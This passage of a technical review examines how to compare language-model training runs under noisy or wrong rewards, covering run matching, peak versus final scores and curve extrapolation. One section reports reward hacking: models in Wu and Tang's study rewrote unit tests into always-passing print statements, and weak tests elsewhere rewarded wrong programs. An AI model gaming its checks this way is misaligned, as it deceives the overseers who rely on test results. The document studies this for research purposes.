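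A stronger test trains both the misspecified run and the clean control for twice the planned length without reducing the learning rate. This needs planning, because a cosine schedule depends on a chosen stopping point. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) notes that extending such a run changes the intended schedule, and that a checkpoint from the middle has already gone through part of the decay. Resuming a run after its schedule ends also causes problems. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) reports that resumed runs end up worse than runs whose cosine schedule covered the full length from the start, so a resumed run could fall short of its ceiling for reasons unrelated to the reward.

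An experimenter could instead keep the learning rate constant for most of the run and lower it only at the end. They could save a checkpoint at step 500, continue at the same rate to step 1,000, and then give copies of both checkpoints the same short decay. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024), a constant rate followed by a decay lasting less than 20% of training matched the final loss of a cosine schedule. All three works concern the initial training of language models on text, so their results may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

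A constant learning rate is risky in reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends one because nobody knows in advance how long a run should be, but Kazakov and Javat (2026) found in *Structure Over Scale* that constant rates made every method they used to train models on hard mathematics problems collapse immediately at their main batch size. A cosine schedule that lowered the rate to 15% of its peak prevented this. Extending only the misspecified run could therefore produce a collapse unrelated to the wrong reward. If the clean control also collapses when extended, the test is invalid and the experimenter needs a lower rate.

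The share of question groups with mixed rewards helps explain why a score stays flat during training, because only those groups give a gradient. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose training questions with a predicted success rate near one half, which makes mixed groups more likely. For the same number of generated tokens, accuracy rose by 1.7 points on one small model and 0.8 on another. Choosing at random from the same candidate questions did not reproduce the gain. If the share of mixed groups is close to zero, more steps of the same kind will probably change little. If the share is high and the score is still flat, the updates may be reinforcing the wrong thing.

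*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of the latter. Zhang trained models on programming problems with weak unit tests, some of which accept wrong programs. On problems where every accepted program sampled before training was wrong, 76.8% of the groups that earned any reward still had mixed rewards, so the gradient had not disappeared. But only 14.9% of these mixed groups contained a correct program, compared with 98.8% of mixed groups on problems with no detected leak. An experimenter who can compute the true reward should therefore count the groups in which right answers earn more reward than wrong ones, as well as the groups with any gradient.

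### A study that doubled its runs

Zhang also ran one of the few extensions designed to check whether a result would hold in longer training. The original experiment compared the weak tests, about three per problem, with a set of about 105. After 400 steps, with five random seeds per condition, the first model trained on the larger set was only 0.20 points ahead on held-out problems, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong had not grown. But the model may have needed more time to learn to exploit the weak tests.

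To answer this, Zhang trained two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b and Llama-3.2-1B, for 800 steps, with three runs for each combination of model and test set, or 12 in total. Every run started from scratch with the learning-rate schedule stretched to 800 steps, which avoids the problems of resuming a run after its learning rate has decayed. Zhang fixed the criterion for growth in advance. The main measure was the share of groups with at least one accepted program in which every accepted program was wrong. To count as growth, this share had to have a clearly positive slope and a higher average in the second half of the run than in the first, and at least one other measure also had to support this.

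None of these conditions held. The estimated slope was about −0.01 percentage points per 100 steps for both models, but the deepseek estimate was more precise. The deepseek runs could reliably detect a slope of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. The Llama runs had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points, so their flat result is much weaker evidence that there was no rise.

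The longer runs tested whether rewarded mistakes were still growing on the same 250 training problems, which is a narrower question than whether a held-out gap closes. The share of these mistakes had levelled off, but neither model had converged, since the share of correct programs and held-out accuracy were still rising in both. An experimenter therefore has to test the particular quantity that the verdict is about.

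### Changes that arrive late

Doubling the length of a run is a convention, and some changes take far longer to appear. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but generalizes to new ones only much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described this in small networks trained on arithmetic-like tables. On one task, accuracy on the training examples was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, while accuracy on held-out examples took nearly a million to reach the same level. Extending that run to 2,000 steps, or even 20,000, would have wrongly suggested that the network could not generalize.

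A network can change steadily inside while its score stays flat. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) worked out how a small network performed modular addition and found that the general method had been forming gradually before the score on held-out data jumped. Late jumps also happen in reinforcement learning, as the puzzle-solving model of Sun and colleagues shows.

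Late success is more likely after some plateaus than others, because something has to keep changing the weights in a useful direction. In the puzzle experiment, rare successes could do this. In the original grokking experiments, the training examples had correct labels, and weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, helped the networks generalize. If a checker accepts almost every answer, rare successes do not stand out and the reward does not favor exact answers. The model could still recover late, but this is much less likely than in a run where right answers are merely scarce.

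Results can also get worse late in training. When Egashira and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, another variant of the algorithm, an approximate-answer run stayed on a plateau until about step 200 and then began to decline. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic checker whose reward separated from the true reward at about step 250, and a language-model judge whose reward did so near step 450. A 200-step experiment would have missed both separations.

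Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, can even disappear and return. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small language models on medium and hard programming problems and deliberately gave them permission to rewrite the tests. They saw the same sequence in both models, across five random seeds each:

- In roughly the first 10 steps, the models often rewrote the tests but seldom gained from it, because their own solutions failed the new tests as well.
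- From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly stopped and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
- After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that always passed.

An experimenter who stopped at step 20 would have reported that the models had tried rewriting the tests and given it up. But the strategy could still return, because honest solutions earned too little reward. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, the honest phase became shorter. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to rewriting the tests, though the other model still did. On the harder problems, Phi-4-mini ended with a hacking rate of 99.9%, according to Gupta and Joshi, and solved only 1.2% of the test problems when it could not alter the tests.

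Wu and Tang acknowledge that the test-rewriting set-up is artificial, but it shows why a temporary improvement does not establish that learning was only delayed. While the faulty reward still reinforces an exploit that the model can find, researchers should conclude that the misspecified run has caught up only if it reaches the control's level and stays there.

### Peak and final scores

If scores can fall during training, "the score of the run" could mean its best score or its last. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports both for its programming experiments. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on correct rewards, peaked at 0.658 on average at about step 59 and ended at 0.505. When the checker inverted its verdicts for a whole group of answers 10% of the time, the score peaked at 0.651 and ended at 0.542.

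The clean runs had a peak score 0.007 higher than the noisy run's, but the noisy run's final score was 0.037 higher. Neither difference is reliable, because there were only two clean runs and one noisy one. The noisy run lost 0.109 after its peak, and the clean runs lost even more. Without the clean runs for comparison, a reader would probably blame the noisy run's fall on the errors.

The peak score is also biased upward, because the highest of several noisy measurements is likely to be one with an upward error. Suppose a model's true level is constant and each evaluation has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of two points. On average, the best of 10 evaluations will be about 3.1 points too high, and the best of 20 about 3.7. A longer run usually has more evaluations, so its peak tends to be higher even if the model learns nothing more. For this reason,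 Plesner and colleagues warn that some of their peak comparisons involve unequal numbers of checkpoints.

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both the peak and final scores. The two runs should have the same evaluation schedule, and the experimenter should choose the best checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another. The peak score then estimates the performance a developer could have kept by stopping in time, and the final score shows how the model performed after continued training. If a misspecified run matches the control's peak but ends far below the control's final score, the wrong reward did not keep the model from learning the task. The experimenter would then need to test whether training on the correct reward can restore what the model later lost.

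## What must be equal when two runs are compared?

A clean control should differ from the misspecified run only in its reward. Experimenters can't fully arrange this, because a wrong reward changes how the model behaves, which changes how much compute each training step takes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained models on math problems with varying shares of wrong reference answers. These models ended up writing responses 5.2% to 23.9% shorter than a model trained on right answers did. After the same number of steps, such a run has probably generated less text than its control, and it would need more steps to generate as much. The experimenter therefore has to choose whether to compare the runs at equal steps or equal text.

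### Five ways to match two runs

A comparison can match any of these:

- training steps, the number of updates to the weights
- generated tokens, the amount of text the model wrote during training
- arithmetic operations, the total computation, including the checker's if the checker is itself a model
- distinct questions, the amount of different material the model saw
- steps on the true reward, leaving out any steps on a wrong one

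A constructed example shows how much the choice matters. The clean control follows the same curve as before, with a ceiling of 0.90 and T = 150. The misspecified run trains on a wrong reward for 300 steps and reaches 0.50. The designer then corrects the reward, and over another 300 steps the run approaches the same ceiling at the control's rate, finishing at 0.85. Its answers are 30% shorter than the control's throughout.

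| Held fixed | Control's length | Control's score | Misspecified run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps (or distinct questions, if none repeats) | 600 steps | 0.88 | Behind by 0.04 |
| Generated tokens (and, roughly, arithmetic) | 420 steps | 0.85 | Level |
| Steps on the true reward | 300 steps | 0.78 | Ahead by 0.07 |

The 30% difference in answer length is realistic. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, Zhu and Kang's clean model averaged 1,343 tokens per answer, and the model trained only on wrong reference answers averaged 932.

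Tokens and arithmetic are better measures to hold equal when the question is what a developer gets for the money. They diverge when one run's checker needs more computation. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that passes some answers to a language model, which raised accuracy by 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time. A run with the faster checker could have used that time to train for about a quarter more steps, which a comparison at equal steps would not count.

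Runs with equal numbers of steps can also differ in how many answers they generate. DAPO discards groups of answers that all earned the same reward and samples new ones, up to 30 batches for a single update in Zhu and Kang's settings. They compared DAPO with plain GRPO on noisy data at equal steps, so DAPO could generate more answers than GRPO did. DAPO still gave no consistent improvement, which makes the negative result more convincing.

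### Total training or training on the true reward?

Matching total training shows how much higher the model would score if the true reward had been used throughout. In the example, the difference is 0.04 after 600 steps. But almost any wrong phase looks harmful by this standard. A run with no training for the first 300 steps and correct training for the next 300 would score about 0.1 below the control.

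Giving both runs the same number of steps on the true reward shows whether the wrong phase left the model worse off than if it had never happened. In the example it left the model better off, since after 300 steps on the true reward the model scored higher starting from 0.50 than the control did starting from zero. If the misspecified run had finished below the control's 0.78, the wrong phase would have harmed the model as well as wasted time. Even then, a longer corrective phase might close the gap.

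The same choice arises when wrong labels are scattered through the training data. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a public dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. They found errors in 372 and corrected them by hand. Five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones. Every run used the same batch size and learning rate and made ten passes through its examples.

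Comparing the runs on the original and corrected labels shows a developer whether fixing the labels is worth the effort. It does not show that the wrong labels themselves harmed the models, because the original set also had fewer right labels, 228 instead of 600. A third run on those 228 examples alone would separate the two effects. If it did no better than the run on all the original examples, the wrong labels did no harm beyond taking the place of right ones. If it did clearly better, the wrong labels were themselves harmful, and deleting them would help even if nobody could correct them.

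Even this third run cannot match the full-set run in both passes and steps. Ten passes through 228 examples take about 36 steps of 64 examples each, compared with about 94 steps for the full set. Reaching 94 steps would take about 26 passes, and the model might start to memorize the examples. An experimenter could try both lengths and check whether the conclusion changes.

### Tuning both runs

A developer usually looks for a learning rate that works well with a correct checker and then uses it for every run. That rate is tuned for the control and may not be the best one for the misspecified run, in which case part of the gap between the two runs comes from the tuning.

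Random errors in the reward may change which learning rate is best. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove that with Dr. GRPO, which skips the division by the standard deviation, random errors multiply the average gradient by J. A higher learning rate would make up for the weaker gradient but also amplify the random fluctuations that the errors add. A lower rate would average out the fluctuations but slow the run further. It is hard to know in advance which is better.

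The experimenter should try the same learning rates on both runs, with the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing the best rate. Choosing the rate with the highest true reward shows how well the misspecified run could have done, but a developer who has only the faulty checker could not make that choice.

Training length also affects the comparison. Zhu and Kang stopped their main mathematics runs after about 600 steps, because no model improved in the next 50. The clean run peaked around then, but the run trained only on wrong reference answers had peaked at about step 200 and then declined. Comparing each run at its own best checkpoint would give a smaller gap than comparing both at the end.

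Some methods that claim to repair noisy rewards may also work partly by changing the settings. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the checker's error rates and replace each reward r with

(r − FPR)/J.

The correction subtracts the false positive rate from each reward and divides the result by J. The subtraction has no effect under Dr. GRPO, because the algorithm already subtracts the group's average reward. The division multiplies every advantage by 1/J, so at J = 0.1 they all grow tenfold. This includes the advantages of wrongly scored answers, because the correction doesn't identify which rewards were wrong. With a simple optimizer and no KL penalty, the correction would be exactly the same as a higher learning rate.

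El Mansouri and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor. The factor should therefore mainly change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, as multiplying the penalty's weight by J would. A fair test would compare the corrected run with uncorrected runs at several learning rates and penalty weights.

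Their results give another reason for that test. Llama-3.2-1B scored 65.69% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, after training on correct rewards. With J = 0.7 and the correction, it scored 71.04%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regularizer, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. But the corrected rewards contain no information that the true rewards lack, so the clean control may have had poor settings or an unlucky run, especially since they used only one random seed per condition. If the control's score is too low, comparing against it understates the losses.

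A correction may also use extra information. For its tests with learned reward models, *Noise-corrected GRPO* set aside about 1,494 of GSM8K's 7,473 training questions to estimate the error rates, which requires knowing the correct answers to those questions. The uncorrected run should be allowed to train on those answers directly.

### Are noisy rewards harmless or destructive?

These choices matter in a dispute over how much harm noisy rewards do. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Their model reached 72.02% on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% when trained on correct rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues found the losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points mentioned in the first section. Zhu and Kang found a loss of 9.0 points on MATH-500 when all the reference answers were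 wrong, and call noisy data destructive.

| | Lv and colleagues | El Mansouri and colleagues | Zhu and Kang (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Flips all rewards for a question | Flips each answer's reward separately | Wrong reference answers |
| Main model | Qwen2.5-7B | Five models, 0.6B to 4B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Algorithm | PPO | Mostly Dr. GRPO, without clipping | GRPO |
| KL penalty | None | 0.01 | None |
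| Length | 150 steps shown, about a third of a pass | Ten passes | Three passes, about 600 steps |
| Score reported | Best | Final | Final |

Part of the disagreement is about how to judge the size of a loss. Lv and colleagues emphasize that 3.8 points is small next to the climb from 5% to over 70%. But they also trained a model with a reward that ignored correctness and paid for phrases such as "First I need to". That model peaked at 70.21%, although its score later declined. Most of the climb therefore required no information about which answers were right. Checking the answers added about 5.6 points, and flipping 40% of the rewards lost about two thirds of that. (The fraction is rough, since each score has a sampling error of about two points on a 500-question test.)

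Other experiments on this test find a similar benefit from rewarding correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points from randomly assigned rewards and 29.1 from true ones, a difference of 7.7. Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong reference answers did about as well as one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so their 9.0-point loss is roughly the whole benefit of checking the answers. A comparison should include a run of the same length trained on a reward that carries no information about correctness. Without it, every checker will appear effective on a benchmark where almost any reward raises scores.

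### How much do the budget and the set-up explain?

Because El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes, some of their losses could be delays. If a run under Dr. GRPO needs 1/J times as many steps as the control (a rule that is only approximate with AdamW), a run with J = 0.1 would end about where the control was after one of its ten passes. Delay could therefore explain much of the largest loss, the 30.7 points that Llama-3.2-1B lost at J = 0.1. It is a poorer explanation at J = 0.7, where the noisy run should end about where the control was after seven passes. For delay to explain the 4.9 points that Qwen3-0.6B lost at that level, the control would have had to gain all of them in its last three passes. Testing the control after every pass would check this with little extra compute, but they tested their models only after the fifth and tenth passes.

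El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the KL penalty lowers a noisy run's ceiling, but they don't show by how much. At a weight of β = 0.01, the effect should be tiny. Even at J = 0.1, the multiplier exp(J/β) from the second section is about 22,000, enough to take a question from 20% accuracy to 99.98%. This calculation is idealized and treats every question separately. The penalty may still slow training, but the lower ceiling can't plausibly account for a loss of ten or thirty points.

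The lack of clipping may have mattered more. In a 50-step test with Llama-3.2-1B, restoring either of two standard forms of clipping raised the scores of noisy runs by 5.7 to 6.8 points, so the original settings were poor for those runs. But the test had no clean run, and clipping might have raised a clean run's score just as much. The test therefore doesn't establish that clipping narrowed the gap to the control, which would be evidence that it removed part of the damage.

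The loss varies widely between models. At J = 0.3 and with the same recipe, it was 0.2 points for Llama-3.2-3B, between 12 and 16 points for three other models, and 27.4 points for Qwen3-4B. Llama-3.2-3B even lost less at J = 0.3 than the 1.8 points it lost at J = 0.7. With one seed per condition, some of this variation must be luck. Lv and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise much less well than their Qwen models, so their headline result is more a finding about one model than about noise.

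The two studies also flipped rewards differently. Lv and colleagues argue that flipping single answers would only slow learning, so they flipped all the answers to a question together as the harder test. Under GRPO, single flips can be worse. If all four answers to a question are right, the model learns nothing from them whether the checker accepts or rejects all of them. But if the checker rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of −1.73 and the model learns to avoid it. Results from Plesner and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, fit this. Flipping 10% of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2.

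Lv and colleagues used a form of PPO in which a second network, the critic, predicts the reward, rather than comparing answers within a group as GRPO does. Their argument may therefore apply to their algorithm but not to GRPO. To find out which difference matters most, someone would have to start with one of the two set-ups and change the algorithm, the model and the type of flip one at a time.

### Random flips and wrong reference answers

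Lv and colleagues disagree with Zhu and Kang mainly because the two studies used different kinds of error. Lv and colleagues used random flips, which reward a different mistake each time. They also trained for less than one pass through their 57,000 questions, so a wrongly scored question was very unlikely to come up again and reinforce the same error. In Zhu and Kang's data, each wrong reference answer was a mistake the starting model had made, and it stayed the same for three passes.

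Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. If that wrong answer is used as the reference, the checker rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J = −0.5 for that question. Flipping 40% of rewards at random gives J = +0.2. A "noise level" of 40% or 100% therefore means little without a description of the errors. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model trained on wrong answers produced them easily and received 149% more reward on average than the model trained on right ones.

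More training on the same data would probably not have closed the gap Zhu and Kang found. The run with only wrong answers had been declining since about step 200. On AIME, even runs with half of the answers wrong showed signs of collapse after step 400, while the clean run kept improving. This is evidence that wrong labels do more than slow learning while they remain in place. Zhu and Kang never corrected the labels partway through a run, so their results don't show whether the damage would last after a correction.

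Zhu and Kang also dispute how earlier researchers built their noisy data. *Spurious Rewards* used reference answers that were supposedly all wrong, and its model finished within 5% of the one trained on clean data on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these answers and found that 8 were right, either because a problem had several valid answers or because a program had marked an equivalent form as wrong. After checking the whole set with language models and inspecting samples by hand, they removed 16.4% of it. This is a serious objection to the claim that models learn well from entirely wrong answers. It doesn't apply to the study by Lv and colleagues, who flipped rewards directly and found that training failed when they flipped half of them. Zhu and Kang's objection to that study is that a real checker is usually a fixed program that gives the same verdict every time.

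The kind of error also helps explain why corrections work in some experiments and fail in others. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction that needs only the false negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, one can estimate this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small second checker. When the original checker rejected right answers because of their format, the corrected run scored 31.2 and the uncorrected run 20.4. As with the other correction, a fair comparison would tune the uncorrected run separately and let it use the second checker's verdicts as rewards.

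Even when Zhu and Kang gave the same correction the true share of wrong reference answers, it did not consistently improve on plain GRPO. An overall error rate can help adjust the strength of the updates, but it doesn't identify which questions have wrong reference answers. Someone has to fix those answers or remove the questions.

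## Can the final level be predicted from an unfinished run?

Most experimenters can't afford to train every pair of runs until both curves level off. A cheaper approach is to fit a formula to the part of each learning curve already observed and use it to estimate the ceiling. If the misspecified run's projected ceiling matched the clean control's, the gap between them would reflect slower learning, not lasting harm, and experimenters wouldn't have to wait for the runs to meet.

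Researchers used this approach long before they trained language models with reinforcement learning. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) describes fitting a formula to a partly trained network's scores to predict its final performance, and cites a 2015 example by Domhan and colleagues. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) reports that most of the formulas were power laws or combinations of them, and that such methods were unstable. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2023), Adriaensen trained a network on artificial learning curves to predict how unfinished real ones would continue. Using its predictions to stop unpromising runs made model selection two to six times faster on 45 of 53 datasets. An experimenter can drop a weak candidate knowing only that it will probably lose, but needs an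 estimate of the final level to tell slower learning from lasting harm.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to reinforcement learning runs:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the held-out score after an amount of compute C, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. The curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

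If R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.9, B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000, the score is 0.55 at C = 1,000 and 0.836 at C = 10,000. Raising B to 2 leaves the first score unchanged and lifts the second to 0.893. Raising C_mid stretches the whole curve to the right. Neither change affects where the curve ends up, so a delay should show up in B and C_mid, and a plateau in A. (Rad and colleagues' title makes the same distinction, between the rate of learning and its fate.)

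### How far the predictions reached

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters on math problems. Every 100 training steps, they tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, and it answered each one 16 times. They used a constant learning rate after a short warm-up, so learning-rate decay could not have flattened the curve.

They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the data, because the score rose almost in a straight line there and the less stable runs often stalled early. Fitting A, B and C_mid all at once is difficult, so they tried every value of A from 0.450 to 0.800 in steps of 0.005 with a range of values for C_mid, found the best B for each pair, and kept the combination with the smallest squared error.

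They checked the fits by continuing the runs, and the new scores closely matched the extrapolated curves. The last two columns of the table come from putting their fitted values into the formula.

| Run | Fit ends at (GPU-hours) | Prediction checked to | C_mid | A | Share of total gain made when the fit ends | Share made at the last check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2,542 | 0.610 | 90% | 97% |
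| Larger model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 4,242 | 0.710 | 90% | 98% |
| Larger batch | 50,000 | 100,000 | 10,909 | 0.645 | 93% | 98% |

The predictions cover many GPU-hours but only a small rise in score. When each fit ended, the run had already made at least 90% of its eventual gain. In the longest run, the score rose by at most 0.03 between 50,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours. These results show that the curve can locate a ceiling once a run is well past its midpoint, but not that it can do so from the early part of a run.

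The errors in A, the fitted ceiling, were small. Across three independent runs of the standard recipe, A varied by at most 0.015, and Khatri and colleagues adopted 0.02 as their margin of error. For the longest run, a fit to the first half gave A = 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. The 0.02 margin covers variation between runs of one stable recipe. Runs with a noisy reward could easily vary more, and the margin does not allow for the formula being wrong.

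The choice of formula can matter far more than the variation between runs. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, R = A − D/C^B, to the longest run, using data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours. This put the ceiling at 1.0, a perfect score, although the run levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the estimate to 0.74, and the power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to late data alone, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 0.645 from either starting point. Late in training the two formulas are nearly the same, because the sigmoid then approaches A − (A − R₀)(C_mid/C)^B. They differ in how they relate the earlier part of the curve to the end, and an early forecast depends on that relationship.

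### Why an early fit cannot find the ceiling

For example, two runs might both start at R₀ = 0.2 and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.9 and a midpoint of 1,000, and the second has a ceiling of 0.7 and a midpoint of 714.

| Compute C | A = 0.9, C_mid = 1,000 | A = 0.7, C_mid = 714 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.264 | 0.261 | 0.002 |
| 300 | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 0.550 | 0.492 | 0.058 |
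| 3,000 | 0.725 | 0.604 | 0.121 |
| 10,000 | 0.836 | 0.667 | 0.170 |

At C = 100, even 16,000 test answers would leave a random error of about 0.003 in each score, more than the difference between the runs. The reason is in the formula. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters and the curve is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B.

For a given B, the early scores depend on A and C_mid only through the ratio (A − R₀)/C_mid^B, which is 0.0007 for both runs. A run with a higher ceiling (A) can therefore have the same early scores as one with a lower ceiling if its C_mid is also larger.

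By C = 300 the runs are 0.014 apart, which a good test might detect. But an experimenter doesn't know B in advance, and letting it vary removes the difference. A curve with A = 0.7, B = 1.08 and C_mid = 595 stays within about 0.001 of the first run from C = 50 to C = 300. By then the first run has made nearly a quarter of its total gain. At C = 10,000, that curve is 0.16 below the first run. Adding test questions would help only slowly, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, but a longer run soon separates the two curves.

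A sigmoid plotted against the logarithm of compute gets steeper until C_mid, its midpoint, and then flattens, so data from before the midpoint show no slowdown from which to infer a ceiling. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, where they trained small models to solve chess puzzles. Most of their runs covered only the part of the curve before saturation, so they fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead of estimating ceilings.

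Fitting a formula with a ceiling can also put the ceiling too low. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) fitted a saturating and a non-saturating growth curve to the first 100 epochs of toy systems that discover equations. The saturating curve fitted those epochs better, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. But it predicted the later epochs worse in all five runs, with typical errors 1.8 to 22 times those of the other curve. This is probably because the systems had not levelled off yet, so the fitted limit had no basis in the data. An experimenter who used the same method on an unfinished run with a wrong reward would report a plateau that did not exist.

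### What moves the ceiling and what only changes the speed

Khatri and colleagues used their fits to sort training choices into those that change A, the fitted ceiling, and those that mainly change the speed. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's loss function with either of two alternatives or adjusting DAPO's upper clipping limit also raised A substantially. Allowing longer answers raised it from 0.610 to 0.645. A fourfold larger batch raised it from 0.605 to 0.645 but moved the midpoint from 2,818 to 10,909 GPU-hours, so the run with the higher ceiling was behind for much of training.

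Other choices mostly affected how fast the model learned. These included how the algorithm averages the loss over answers, how it normalizes advantages, and whether it penalizes long answers. The normalization result comes from runs with ordinary math checkers, so it does not contradict the slow final stretch of training that theory predicts with random false negatives.

Some of the evidence about ceilings is weaker than the long runs suggest, because many of the first comparisons lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. That leaves fewer than 20 test points after the early part of each run is dropped. The original baseline also became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its low fitted ceiling may be partly due to instability that had already begun.

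The same choice could also move the ceiling in one recipe but not in another. After combining their best settings, Khatri and colleagues restored one setting at a time to its original value and trained for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every fitted ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin, even with the lower precision or DAPO's loss. With DAPO's loss, B fell from 2.01 to 1.77, so the run was slower. The ceiling, A, therefore depends on the whole set-up. The effect of reward errors on the ceiling presumably does too, since in theory it depends on the KL penalty. None of these comparisons involved a deliberately wrong reward.

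### Sigmoid or straight line?

The main alternative to the sigmoid is the log-linear law,

R(C) = R₀ + b · ln(C/C_ref),

where b is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. Each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. No score can rise forever, so the law must fail eventually, but it can be hard to distinguish from a sigmoid for a long time. For the run with A = 0.9 and C_mid = 1,000, a straight line through the midpoint stays within 0.005 of the curve from C = 500 to C = 2,000. At C = 20,000, the line predicts an impossible score of 1.07, while the curve gives 0.87.

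Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using two training runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. One run used only mathematics problems, and the other also included some coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute because answers grew longer. The laws were often almost indistinguishable over those 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened and followed the sigmoid more closely on several tests.

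Predictions were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all five tests, but less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues tested their model on problems from the same collection as its training problems. Cheng and colleagues also tested skills that the training data did not directly cover, and the curves for those skills were less regular. A held-out test far from the training task is therefore a poor basis for estimating a ceiling.

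The ceilings fitted by Cheng and colleagues show why comparing values of A from separate fits can mislead. On MATH-500, the mathematics run scored 87.4% at step 200 and the mixed run 88.3%, but the fitted ceilings were 100% and 90.4%. The 100% is the highest value the fit allowed, and the midpoint for that run is near the end of the fitted range. Taken literally, the two ceilings would mean that adding coding problems lowered the model's long-run score by almost ten points. Cheng and colleagues say that such values do not establish long-run ceilings.

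The fitted ceiling also depends on the unit of compute. For the mixed run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. Both fits used the same scores, but the spacing along the horizontal axis differed because later steps took longer. The experimenter should choose the unit before fitting and check whether using another unit changes the verdict.

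Cheng and colleagues also derive both laws from a simplified model in which training shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies. The derivation shows that each law is a good approximation over a limited range, which explains why both fit well but are unreliable for long forecasts. The log-linear law is a useful check on the sigmoid. If the log-linear law predicts later scores as well as the sigmoid does, the data do not yet show a ceiling.

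### Testing whether two runs share a ceiling

Estimating two ceilings separately and subtracting one from the other adds together the errors of both. A better design asks whether a single ceiling can explain both runs. Khatri and colleagues did half of this. When their fitted ceilings turned out to be close, they fixed A at the average for all the runs, fitted the curves again and compared the speeds. That procedure assumes a shared ceiling. Testing the assumption takes a few more steps:

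1. Before looking at the results, choose the formula, the unit of compute, the early part to leave out, and the point after which all scores are set aside.
2. Train the clean control and the misspecified run from the same starting model, with a constant learning rate and the same test schedule.
3. Fit both curves with one shared A but a separate B and C_mid for each run.
4. Fit them again with a separate A for each run as well.
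5. Use both fits to predict the scores that were set aside, and compare the squared errors.

If a shared ceiling predicts the later scores about as well as separate ceilings do, the results are compatible with a delay. If separate ceilings predict them clearly better, and the misspecified run has the lower ceiling, that is evidence of a plateau while the reward stays wrong. The fit to the earlier scores cannot show which version is right, because the one with separate ceilings has an extra free parameter and always fits them at least as well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends the same kind of check for scaling laws in general, holding out some budgets and testing whether the law predicts the results at those budgets.

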